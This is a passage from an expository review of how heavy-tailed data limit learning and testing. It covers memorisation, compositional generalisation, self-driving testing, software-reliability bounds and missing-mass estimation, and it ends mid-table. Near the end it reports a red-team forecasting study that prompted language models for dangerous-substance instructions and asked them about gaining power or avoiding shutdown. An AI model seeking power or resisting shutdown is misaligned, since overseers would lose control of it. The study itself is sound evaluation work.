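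We can't tell from an exponent of 0.28 which theory is right, because the counting model gives 0.28 if $a$ is about 1.39 and the noise argument gives it if $a$ is about 2.27. Measured values of $a$ are close to 1 for common words and approach 2 only for rare words, although Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call $a = 2$ a moderate tail like that of natural language. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained Chinchilla with AdamW, which the noise argument does not cover.

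### Repeated passes over the same data

When new data run short, developers train on the same examples several times. In the noise argument, this does not help. A second pass repeats the rare examples, but it also repeats the arbitrary labels of the common ones, so signal and noise both double. (This holds until the network begins to fit those labels individually.)

Training on the same examples repeatedly can help when labels are reliable and the network learns only a little from each example. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) analyse this case for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. They ask how many new examples a single pass would need to match $K$ passes over $N$ examples.

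In one of their models, inputs follow a Zipf distribution, each kind of input has one weight to learn, and labels contain no noise. Rarer kinds also have weaker features, with squared strength $i^{-b}$ at rank $i$, so SGD moves a rare kind's weight only slightly each time that kind appears.

With one pass, the loss falls as $N^{-(a+b-1)/(a+b)}$. This is slower than counting suggests, because SGD may not finish learning the weight for a rare kind even after several examples of it. Up to a limit of order $N^{b/a}$, making $K$ passes is about as good as having $K$ times as much data. Beyond that limit, further passes barely reduce the loss, which falls as $N^{-(a+b-1)/a}$, the same rate as for a learner that mastered every kind after one example. Repetition can therefore make up for weak features but not for kinds missing from the data.

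For example, with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, halving the loss takes 2.8 times as much data if SGD makes one pass, and twice as much if it makes enough passes, which is roughly 1,000 for a million examples. In a simulation by Yan and colleagues with $a = 3.5$ and $b = 1$, the limit grew as $N^{0.279}$, close to the predicted $N^{0.286}$.

They also analyse a model with noisy labels in which every feature carries at least a fixed minimum of information, so there is no heavy tail. In this model, repeating the data stops helping after about $\log N$ passes. The benefit of repetition also depends on a constant learning rate (the size of the steps SGD takes). If the rate decreases during training, a single pass comes within a constant factor of the lowest achievable error. Neither model has both noisy labels and a heavy tail, so neither is a direct test of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument.

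Yan and colleagues trained a language model with 0.3 billion parameters for 100 passes over data sets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. Repeated text was nearly as good as new text for about five passes. With a data set of one billion tokens, $K$ passes were worth only $0.75K$ passes' worth of new text after about five passes, and larger data sets reached this point later. The earlier formula in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* assumed that the benefit of repetition does not depend on the size of the data set. Both studies measured average loss, not errors on rare inputs.

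### Inputs whose answers vary

Some inputs remain difficult because their correct answers are unpredictable. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) models a task in which most answers vary little and a few vary enormously. The "hard tail" is the set of inputs on which the system is most likely to fail, either because their answers vary widely or because the system has had too little training. More training shrinks only the second group. In the model, how much an answer varies is independent of the input's features, so a hard input need not be unusual.

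The system learns one linear layer on top of fixed features, from a single random answer per training input. Levi allows $k$ attempts at each test input and assumes a perfect checker recognises any success. The share of inputs on which all $k$ attempts fail falls as a power of $k$, and training increases the exponent.

With few training examples, the system predicts poorly even for inputs with fairly stable answers, so these inputs also look hard. More data corrects the predictions, and the exponent rises until it reaches a limit set by the inputs whose answers vary most. If the exponent rises from 1 to 3, ten times as many attempts reduce the failures by a factor of 1,000 instead of 10. At the limit, more training data still lowers the failure rate but no longer makes it fall faster as the number of attempts $k$ grows. Levi therefore recommends using computation for training until the exponent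 is close to its limit, and for extra attempts after that.

Levi tested the prediction on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs labelled by many people, treating their disagreement as the variation in the answers. A second test used a small language model trained on 10 to 6,309 solutions to school mathematics problems, all written by a larger model. In both tests, the exponent rose with more training data and then levelled off. The limit may differ between systems, since Levi allows that a stronger model could make the task itself easier.

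A persistent failure therefore doesn't prove that the data lack similar examples. If people disagree about what a photograph shows, a thousand more labels will give a more precise estimate of how much they disagree, but won't resolve the disagreement.

### Fitting examples seen only once

A learner must use examples of kinds it has seen only once to reach even the counting rate. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that with heavy-tailed data a learner must fit these isolated examples exactly to get close to the lowest possible error, even though some are outliers or have the wrong label. In standard statistical theory, that risk is a reason not to fit them exactly.

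Suppose that $n$ training examples contain two singletons. The first belongs to a kind with a probability of about $1/n$, which has a 63% chance of appearing again in the next $n$ inputs. The second belongs to a kind so rare that it will practically never return. Only the first is worth remembering, but the learner has seen each kind once and cannot tell which is which, so it has to fit both.

Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the error:

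$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of singletons not fitted}).$$

The factor $\tau_1$ is the average probability of a kind, given that it has appeared exactly once. When a distribution has very few kinds with probability near $1/n$, $\tau_1$ is negligible, and ignoring kinds seen only once adds little error. Heavy-tailed distributions, however, have many kinds with probability near $1/n$.

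Feldman's example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds of input, the $i$-th most common having frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one the learner fails to fit adds about $0.47/n$ to its error. The missing mass is also about 17%. If there are ten equally common labels, the best possible learner gets about 15% of new inputs wrong, because it has to guess the labels of unseen kinds and is right one time in ten. A learner that fits no singletons gets about 22% wrong.

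The argument assumes that a singleton's label cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. It also applies to mislabelled singletons if the label in the data is still the most likely one. It does not apply to a mislabelled example of a common kind, because the other examples of that kind show that its label is wrong.

Feldman calls a label memorised if the system predicts it after training with that example but probably would not after training without it. Privacy methods that limit the influence of each example also limit memorisation, and they reduce accuracy. In results Feldman cites, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST (handwritten digits). According to the theory, accuracy falls most on rarer groups within the data.

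*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tests for this effect in trained networks. Feldman and Zhang estimated how removing a training example would change the predictions for that example and for the test examples. The networks had memorised outliers and mislabelled examples, but also examples that made them considerably more accurate on similar-looking test images. Feldman and Zhang considered this strong support for the theory.

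*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the tests to language tasks. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, says that networks probably memorise every example from the tail, including useless and mislabelled ones. Only some of these examples improve predictions on test data. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), describes an information-theoretic proof that accurate learners must memorise singletons. It also cautions that the proofs may not apply to typical data sets, and that memorisation can do harm when many labels are wrong.

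### Combining rare parts

In Feldman's theory, a memorised example helps only with further inputs of the same kind. But it can help much more if its parts also occur in other kinds of input. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) analyses a linear model in which each input contains a handful of features and the answer is the sum of their contributions. A few features are common, and the rest are rare.

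A learner can work out what a new feature contributes from a single example if it already knows what the example's other features contribute. Suppose a training example contains two common features and one feature that occurs in no other example. The learner knows from many other examples that the common features contribute 3 and 4. If the answer is 9, the new feature must contribute 2. Zhou and colleagues prove that, without noise and with $a$ above 1, the learner can recover nearly all the features in its data, including most of those it has seen only once.

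A learner that has learned what each feature contributes can add up those contributions in combinations it has never seen. Suppose two features each occur independently in one input in a million. They occur together in one input in a trillion, so a learner that treats the pair as a separate kind of input needs about a trillion examples to see it once. A learner that adds up contributions needs only a few million, enough to see each feature separately.

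Noise weakens the result because the estimate for a feature seen once includes all the noise in that one example, and these errors accumulate when an input contains several such features. Zhou and colleagues also require $a$ to be above 2 to derive their error rate for noisy answers. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, errors were larger at $a = 1$, where rare features often appear together and are harder to separate.

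#### Experiments with digits and characters

Zhou and colleagues also trained neural networks to add three handwritten digits. Low digits were far more common than high ones in the 32,000 training examples, with 0 appearing 77,435 times and 8 only 955 times. They varied the number of 9s and tested the networks on sums that included at least one 9, most of them in combinations absent from the training data. The three networks that processed each image separately before combining the results did well, but a fourth, which processed the three images together from the first layer, did much worse.

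In a harder test, the researchers added ten handwritten characters from other alphabets and gave each a value from 0 to 9. Each character appeared in exactly one training example. The test examples contained two of these characters, a combination absent from the training data. The three networks that processed images separately had test losses of 0.14 to 0.18, and the fourth had a loss of 23.

The researchers then repeated the training with strong weight decay, which penalises large weights and makes memorisation harder. Losses on the training data rose only slightly, to between 0.02 and 0.05, but the three successful networks' losses on the new combinations rose to between 0.64 and 2.87. This supports the view that the networks needed the memorised characters, although weight decay affects more than memorisation.

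The character test used the same images as the training data, so it measured whether networks could recombine what they had memorised, not whether they could recognise a character in someone else's handwriting. The successful networks also had an advantage because their design already divided the input into the three parts that the task required. Zhou and colleagues add that memorising a rare feature can make a network worse at combining features if the feature has the wrong label or happens to coincide with something irrelevant.

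#### Learning rules from whole sequences

A language model has to learn the parts from data. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart's experiments with artificial grammars show how it can do this and why it needs so much data. In these grammars, each rule replaces a symbol with a short group of symbols, and applying the rules repeatedly turns one symbol into a long sequence. In one experiment, 1,024 rules could generate about $10^{15}$ sequences of 16 tokens. A network could learn all the rules but memorise only a tiny fraction of the sequences.

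Groups of tokens that the rules generate from the same hidden symbol have the same statistical relation to the label of the whole sequence. A network can recognise that they belong together once it has enough examples to distinguish this relation from chance. Cagnetta and colleagues calculate that a classifier needs about $v m^{L-1}/f$ examples to learn a rule. Here $v$ is the number of symbols at each level, $m$ the number of rules per symbol, $L$ the number of levels, and $f$ the probability that the grammar chooses this rule for its symbol.

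With 25 symbols, 25 rules per symbol and two levels, the network needs about $625/f$ examples. A learner that only has to see the rule once needs about $12.5/f$, because each sequence has two places where the rule's symbol, one of 25, could occur. The extra examples let the network apply the rule in sequences it has never seen. The number of examples is still inversely proportional to $f$, which explains why the error falls at the counting rate after a long delay. The network cannot deduce rare rules from frequent ones, so it has to learn each rare rule from examples of that rule.

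Under the noise argument, by contrast, the number of examples needed is proportional to $1/p^2$, because common examples in the network of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua disturb the weights for every rare input. In the grammar calculation, only examples that contain a group of tokens add noise to the estimate for that group.

One of the grammar experiments combined a heavy tail with ambiguous answers. A small network had to predict the second of two tokens when the first allowed several continuations, some much rarer than others. The excess loss still fell at the counting rate, so a heavy tail and ambiguous answers are not enough to halve the exponent. The experiment does not test the noise argument exactly, because the rare items were continuations instead of inputs.

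In the experiment with 1,024 rules, the network predicted the last token of each sequence. Each additional level of the grammar takes about 64 times as much data to learn and reduces the excess loss to about a quarter, so the excess loss falls with data with an exponent of 1/3, whatever the value of $a$. Within any level, however, a rule that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much data to learn.

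### Do rare kinds share parts with common ones?

Whether learning is slower or faster than the counting model predicts depends mainly on whether rare kinds of input share parts with common ones. An input that combines two independent parts, each occurring in one input in a thousand, has a probability of one in a million. A learner that can combine the parts needs a few thousand examples, while one that has to store the input as a whole needs about a million. If the noise argument is right, SGD with $d = 1{,}000$ needs about a billion.

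The shared parts must also help determine the answer. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's construction, the rare inputs in a group share a direction and a hidden unit, but their labels can be independent, so learning one does not help with the next. Arbitrary facts are similar, since you can't work out a poet's date of birth from the poet's name and nationality. An overturned lorry in fog is rare, but obstacles and fog are each more common, and a system that knows how to respond to both has at least a starting point.

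A learner that can combine familiar parts gains much more on rare combinations than on the average input. Suppose each input is an ordered pair of parts, and each part independently follows a Zipf distribution with $a = 2$. After a million examples, a learner that stores whole pairs gets about 0.46% of new inputs wrong, and a learner that has mastered every part it has seen gets about 0.10% wrong. With a hundred times as much data, the first learner's error rate falls by a factor of about eight and the second's falls only slightly more, by a factor of ten. All the second learner's remaining errors involve a part that is missing from the data.

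## How much failure remains after long testing and repair?

Developers of safety-critical systems often run a system until it fails, fix the cause, and run it again. In 2018 Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, called this the "drive/fail/fix" process for self-driving cars. He warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that if surprises on the road have a heavy tail, the process may never make the cars safe enough.

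### Two systems that fail equally often

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, illustrates the problem with two imaginary self-driving systems. Each meets a dangerous surprise (a situation it handles wrongly) once per million miles on average. One system has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The other has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Both drive a billion test miles, and their developers fix each kind of surprise perfectly after it first occurs.

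If a kind of surprise turns up at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance that it stays hidden for $t$ miles is $e^{-\lambda t}$. For the system with 100 kinds, $\lambda t$ is 10, so each kind has a 0.005% chance of staying hidden. There is a 99.5% chance that the developers have found and fixed all 100. The expected failure rate drops to one per 22 billion miles.

For the system with 100,000 kinds, $\lambda t$ is 0.01, and 99% of the kinds are still hidden after the same billion miles. Its developers have made about 995 repairs, ten times as many as the other team, but the average distance between surprises has grown only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Halving the failure rate would take 69 billion miles and 50,000 repairs.

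Koopman calls this limit on progress the heavy tail testing ceiling. Strictly speaking, neither of his systems has a heavy tail, because each has a finite list of equally likely surprises. The table compares them with systems whose surprises follow an infinite Zipf distribution. All five start at one surprise per million miles, and the figures give the average distance between surprises after testing with perfect repair.

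| Kinds of surprise | After 1 billion miles | After 100 billion miles | After 1 trillion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, equally likely | 22 billion | effectively no surprises left | effectively no surprises left |
| Zipf, $a = 2$ | 46 million | 460 million | 1.4 billion |
| Zipf, $a = 1.25$ | 3.7 million | 9.2 million | 15 million |
| Zipf, $a = 1.1$ | 1.7 million | 2.5 million | 3.1 million |
| 100,000, equally likely | 1.01 million | 2.7 million | 22 billion |

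The system with 100,000 kinds makes the least progress in the first billion miles but is almost fully repaired after a trillion. With $a = 1.1$, a trillion miles of testing only triples the distance between surprises. Developers therefore can't tell from slow early progress whether they face a long list of surprises that they could finish or one that never ends.

### A bound on the remaining failures

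Software engineers studied the same cycle long before anyone tested self-driving cars. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive an upper limit on the failure rate that can remain after testing, without assuming anything about how often each fault, or defect in the program, causes a failure. A fault corresponds to one kind of surprise in Koopman's example.

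A fault with rate $\lambda$ is still in the program after a time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$. As with kinds of input and the missing mass, very common and very rare faults both contribute little. The derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $e^{-\lambda t}(1 - \lambda t)$, which is zero at $\lambda = 1/t$, so the contribution is largest there:

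$$\lambda e^{-\lambda t} \le \frac{1}{et}.$$

A program that started with $N$ faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

$$\frac{N}{et}.$$

Berend and Kontorovich's bound of $m/(en)$ on the missing mass has the same form, with $m$ kinds in place of $N$ faults and $n$ examples in place of the testing time.

For Koopman's system with 100 kinds of surprise, the bound after a billion miles is one surprise per 27 million miles. The true rate is about 800 times lower, but the bound still guarantees a large improvement on the original rate of one per million miles. For the system with 100,000 kinds, the bound after the same distance is one surprise per 27,000 miles, which is useless because the system did much better than that before any testing. The bound only starts to guarantee an improvement after 37 billion miles. At 100 billion miles, every kind has a rate of exactly $1/t$,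 so the bound equals the true expected rate of one surprise per 2.7 million miles.

If the number of faults $N$ is infinite, the bound gives no information. Bishop and Bloomfield describe the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely rare faults, in which testing and repair leave the failure rate unchanged.

#### What the bound assumes

The derivation assumes that the inputs keep the same distribution, that developers correct each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that removing one fault does not change the failure rates of the others. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that the bound tolerates some violations in the long run. When people start using the program in a new way, failures increase and then decline again. A correction may introduce a new fault, but further testing also limits how much that fault can add to the failure rate.

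If a fault has to cause $d$ failures before developers correct it, the bound becomes $Nd/(et)$. Imperfect repair can increase the actual failure rate by a much larger factor. After a billion miles of testing, Koopman's system with 100 kinds reaches one surprise per 22 billion miles if every repair works, but one per 148 million if each repair works only half the time.

Programmers can usually fix conventional software by finding the faulty line and changing it, but with a learned system, developers add training examples and hope that the behaviour changes. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman warns that this may not work even when developers know exactly what went wrong. He cites a March 2026 report that a school district tried to help the robotaxi company Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses, but the effort failed. Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning, in which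 a single network learns the whole driving task, makes unwanted behaviour hard to remove, but he presents this as speculation.

He also points out that the world keeps changing. If one new kind of surprise arises for every ten million miles of driving, even perfect repair leaves about one surprise per ten million miles in the long run, because each new kind causes a failure before anyone can repair the system to handle it.

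#### How well the bound fits real programs

Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with the failure records of several programs. In the PODS experiment, three versions of a program had 31 distinct faults in total. Most intervals between failures were longer than the bound required, and the worst exception came from a fault that a correction had introduced. In the Tropico-R telephone switching system, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the guaranteed minimum. It was lower at some later stages, apparently because new installations used the software differently.

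These comparisons were made in hindsight. Bishop and Bloomfield used the known number of faults for PODS, and for the other programs they assumed one and a half times the number already found. To make a forecast, a developer has to estimate $N$ beforehand, for instance from the length of the program. Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, notes that the bound is invalid if the program has more faults than estimated. For a self-driving car, there is no measure like program length from which to estimate how many kinds of unexpected situation it could meet on the road.

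### How widely do fault rates differ?

The bound is exact only if every fault has a failure rate of $1/t$. In real programs, the rates differ enormously. Adams (1984), in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, analysed faults in widely used IBM software. About a third of these faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years at a single installation. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, summarise Adams's finding that a small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures.

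Such data are scarce because calculating a failure rate requires a record of how much people used the software as well as a list of its faults, and most data sets contain only the faults. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) explains that IBM had both because it charged customers for machine use.

Adams described the rates with a power law. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) reports that Mullen later found a better fit with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve. The standard deviation of these logarithms, $\sigma$, was between 2.56 and 3.51 for five IBM products. With $\sigma = 3$, the middle 95% of faults have rates that span a factor of about 130,000. The faults with the highest rates, about one in 740, together cause half of all failures,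 so testing makes rapid progress at first and then slows down.

Bishop and Bloomfield suggest a reason for this shape. A program reaches a particular piece of code only after taking a series of branches, so the chance of reaching it is the product of the branches' probabilities. Products of many independent factors tend towards a log-normal distribution. In a program of about 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency, the execution frequencies of different blocks of code were close to log-normal. The failure rates of the 28 faults they tested were also close to the prediction. Traffic situations may have a similar structure, since a rare situation often combines several more common circumstances, but this is only an analogy.

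How fast the failure rate falls during long testing depends on whether the faults' failure rates follow a power law or a log-normal distribution. Under a power law like Zipf's, each lower range of failure rates contains more faults than the one above it, so the remaining failure rate falls more slowly than $1/t$ indefinitely. A log-normal distribution behaves like this at first, but the number of faults per range eventually declines, and the failure rate then falls faster than $1/t$. If developers know that the distribution is log-normal with $\sigma = 3$, they can replace the bound $N/(2.7t)$ with the tighter bound $N/(7.5t)$.

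The number of faults already found is a poor guide to how many remain. Fenton and Neil describe a study of two releases of a large commercial system, in which almost all the faults found before release were in modules that had almost no failures afterwards. Those modules may have received the most thorough testing, but Fenton and Neil had no record of testing effort to check this.

### Estimating what remains from singletons

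The missing mass is the probability that the next input will be of a kind absent from the test log, and testers can estimate it without knowing the number of faults. The Good-Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of singletons (kinds that occur exactly once) by the number of examples $n$. If a log of 10,000 inputs contains 120 singletons, the estimate is $120/10{,}000$, or 1.2%, which is about one in 83 further inputs.

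Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, give a simple reason why the share of singletons estimates the missing mass. If one input is removed from a log of $n$, its kind is absent from the other $n-1$ exactly when the input was a singleton. The share of singletons is therefore the share of inputs that would have been new to a log of the others. On average, this share exactly equals the missing mass after $n-1$ examples, whatever the distribution.

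The same argument applies if we count only the kinds of input on which a system fails. Suppose both of Koopman's systems drive 100 million miles, and the developers log every surprise but repair nothing until the end. Each log contains about 100 surprises. For the system with 100 kinds, about 37 kinds occur once, 18 occur twice, and 8 occur more often. The estimated rate after the developers repair everything in the log is 37 surprises per 100 million miles, or one per 2.7 million miles. For the system with 100,000 kinds, nearly every surprise in the log is of a different kind, so the estimated rate after repair is still about 100 per 100 million miles, almost the same as before.

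Both estimates match the true expected rates. Their typical errors are about 23% for the system with 100 kinds and 10% for the other. These errors are small enough to tell the two systems apart after 100 million miles, a tenth of the distance in Koopman's example. But after ten million miles, each log would contain about ten surprises, nearly all different, and the developers could not tell the systems apart.

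To count singletons, the developers must decide when two surprises are of the same kind, which in practice means deciding whether one repair would fix both. If they divide situations too finely, they will find too many singletons and overestimate the remaining failures. The estimate also doesn't measure how much harm the unseen failures would do.

#### Why heavy tails make estimation easier

The estimator is reliable when the log contains many singletons, as it does with heavy-tailed inputs, because random variation then matters less. A million examples from a Zipf distribution with $a = 2$ include about 690 singletons, and the typical error of the estimate is about 5%. With $a = 1.1$, there are about 320,000 singletons, and the typical error is 0.2%. Ayed and colleagues show that the relative error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(2a)}$ for Zipf distributions, and that no estimator can improve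 on this rate for all of them. Developers can therefore measure the remaining failures more precisely when the tail is heavier, which is also when more testing does less to reduce them.

With a light tail, the number of singletons may not grow with $n$. If each kind is half as likely as the one before, the expected number is about 1.4 for any large $n$. One log may contain three singletons and another none, even though the missing mass is similar. The estimate of that mass is small in absolute terms, as it should be, but it can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

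Mossel and Ohannessian first proved that no estimator can avoid this problem for every distribution. They start with kinds that have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They then split each kind after the first into two parts, one with a quarter of its probability and the other with three quarters, and can choose at each step which part gets the larger share.

When two distributions make opposite choices at one step, a sample of a suitable size has a small but fixed chance of being exactly the same for both, and of including the first part of the split kind but not the second or anything rarer. The missing mass is then 7/5 as large in one case as in the other. An estimator has to give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong by at least a sixth in one of them. Mossel and Ohannessian pick the distribution on which the estimator does worse, then repeat the argument at the next step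 with about twice as much data. This produces a single distribution on which the estimator keeps failing as the data grow.

The chance of such identical data in the proof is at least about 1 in 5,000, and Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to find the highest value. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it does not show that ordinary estimates are usually bad. Good-Turing also works for some tails that are lighter than Zipf's but heavier than the repeated halving in the proof. Mossel and Ohannessian similarly prove that no method can reliably estimate, for every distribution of numerical measurements, the chance that the next measurement exceeds all earlier ones.

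### Testing without a failure

A test with no failures has no singleton failures, so the Good-Turing estimate of the failure rate is zero, which is far too optimistic for a short test. A standard calculation gives an upper limit instead. If the probability of failure per trial is $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. This falls to about 5% when $pn$ is 3, so after $n$ trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that $p$ is at most $3/n$.

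Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, applied this calculation to cars, treating each mile as a trial. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no more deadly would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

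Koopman uses a similar rule of thumb. To check that critical mishaps happen no more than once per 100 million miles, he recommends testing for three to ten times that distance. He calculates that a billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world, and says the cars should have fewer than ten critical mishaps over that distance. That would put the measured rate below the target, but 95% confidence that the true rate is also below it requires four mishaps or fewer. After nine, the true rate could still be one per 64 million miles.

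These calculations count failures regardless of cause, so they work equally well for light and heavy tails. They assume that the test miles are typical of the miles the cars will drive later, and that the software stays the same. After a software change, the earlier miles count as evidence only if the change did not make anything worse.

#### How far a clean record extends

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examine what a long record without failures says about the future. Suppose that every failure rate seemed equally plausible before testing. After a time $t$ without failure, the chance of surviving a further time $s$ is

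$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours, and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. Some aircraft systems are supposed to fail no more than once in a billion hours. To have even a 50% chance of running that long, such a system would first have to run in testing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing alone cannot establish such low failure rates in advance.

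Other evidence can support a longer forecast, but it has to be strong. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, use an estimate of the number of faults to calculate a program's worst-case chance of surviving a further period of use. The formula, which Pai also gives, adds the probability that testing exposes a fault to the probability that the fault stays hidden both in testing and in later use. If both periods are equally long, a single fault has at most a 25% chance of staying hidden in testing and then causing a failure, whatever its rate. With ten independent faults, the worst-case chance of at least one such failure is 94%. Evidence that a program has at most one fault would therefore be valuable, but if there could be thousands of faults, the calculation gives no useful assurance.

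### Forecasting rare behaviour at deployment scale

Language models pose the same problem on a larger scale, because developers test them on hundreds or thousands of queries and then deploy them to answer billions. By the $3/n$ rule, a model that gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test queries could still give 300 harmful answers to the next 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast failures more precisely by measuring how close each query came to producing one.

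A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. This probability can be far too low to cause a failure in testing and still be measured by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.

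Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues argue from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, that $-\log Q(n)$ should fall as a power of $n$ when $n$ is large. They fit this relation to the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then extrapolate to larger $n$.

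Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Then $-\log Q$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the forecast probability is 0.2% for the top query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top query in 100,000. This forecast can be made even if no query in the test produced a harmful answer.

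#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on the company's Claude models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, they generated 100,000 queries asking how to make it. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. In most experiments, the behaviour was outputting one specific harmful sentence, because the probability of a specific sentence takes little computation to calculate.

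The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and this average describe the same forecasts, those outside a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer would not know in advance which forecasts would be this far off.

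The direction of the error also matters, since an underestimate gives false reassurance. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of only the top ten, did so 72% of the time. The gap was wider in forecasts of how often a query's elicitation probability would exceed a high threshold that few or no test queries had crossed. The average error in these forecasts was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the first method and between 3.3 and 4.0 for the simpler one. A distribution that fits ordinary queries well can therefore be badly wrong about rare ones.

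Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once. This chance can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

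Real harmful answers can take many forms, so the researchers ran a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku that counted any answer containing a key term. They sampled 100 to 500 answers per query to estimate the probability of such an answer. The forecasts were more accurate in this test, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were also much higher. The method correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

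In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Their forecasts of how often the model would choose the undesirable answer were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for the log-normal method. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does in a real task.

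The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude more queries than the tests did. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since that requires extending the line on the graph only slightly. But when they used it to choose between models for generating attacks, it tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially in longer forecasts. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first attempts fail. A forecast based on earlier queries does not account for these new ones.

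## Do larger language models and corpora remove errors on rare facts?

A language model cannot work out most names, dates and titles from other things it has learned. Such facts therefore nearly fit the counting model's assumption that a learner must acquire each kind of input separately. Smith and colleagues summarise two studies from 2023 that linked models' accuracy on facts to how often those facts appear. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on a question correlated strongly with the number of training documents that mention its subject, and Mallen and colleagues found that models' stored knowledge was reliable only for popular subjects.

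Kandpal and colleagues also found that accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters in BLOOM, a family of language models, according to Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). Under this relationship, each further gain of ten percentage points requires multiplying the number of parameters by the same factor.

Models have since become much better at rare facts. Li and a few colleagues regularly ask new models about Hackergame, a computer-security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised the contest but invented names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from the 2023 contest, and by April 2026 several models could list challenges from several years. We can't tell from this anecdote whether larger models or more text about the contest caused the improvement.

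### Recall by model size and topic

Smith and colleagues measured both effects together. They prompted 38 models, some of them variants of the same model, to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the publication catalogue OpenAlex, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32 works. An automated service checked the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of 8,913 references, and a language model rated their relevance. The researchers multiplied each reference's authenticity by its relevance to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

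The main analysis covers 16 models from four families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Average quality $q$ follows an S-shaped curve:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19.$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, and $S$ is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex. The formula explains 60% of the variance across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone explains 42%, and the topic's frequency adds 18 percentage points. Within single model families, Smith and colleagues report 74–94%, but each of those fits uses only three to six models.

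The value of a larger model or a larger literature depends on where on the curve a model starts:

| Quality at the start | With ten times the parameters | With ten times the literature on the topic |
|---|---|---|
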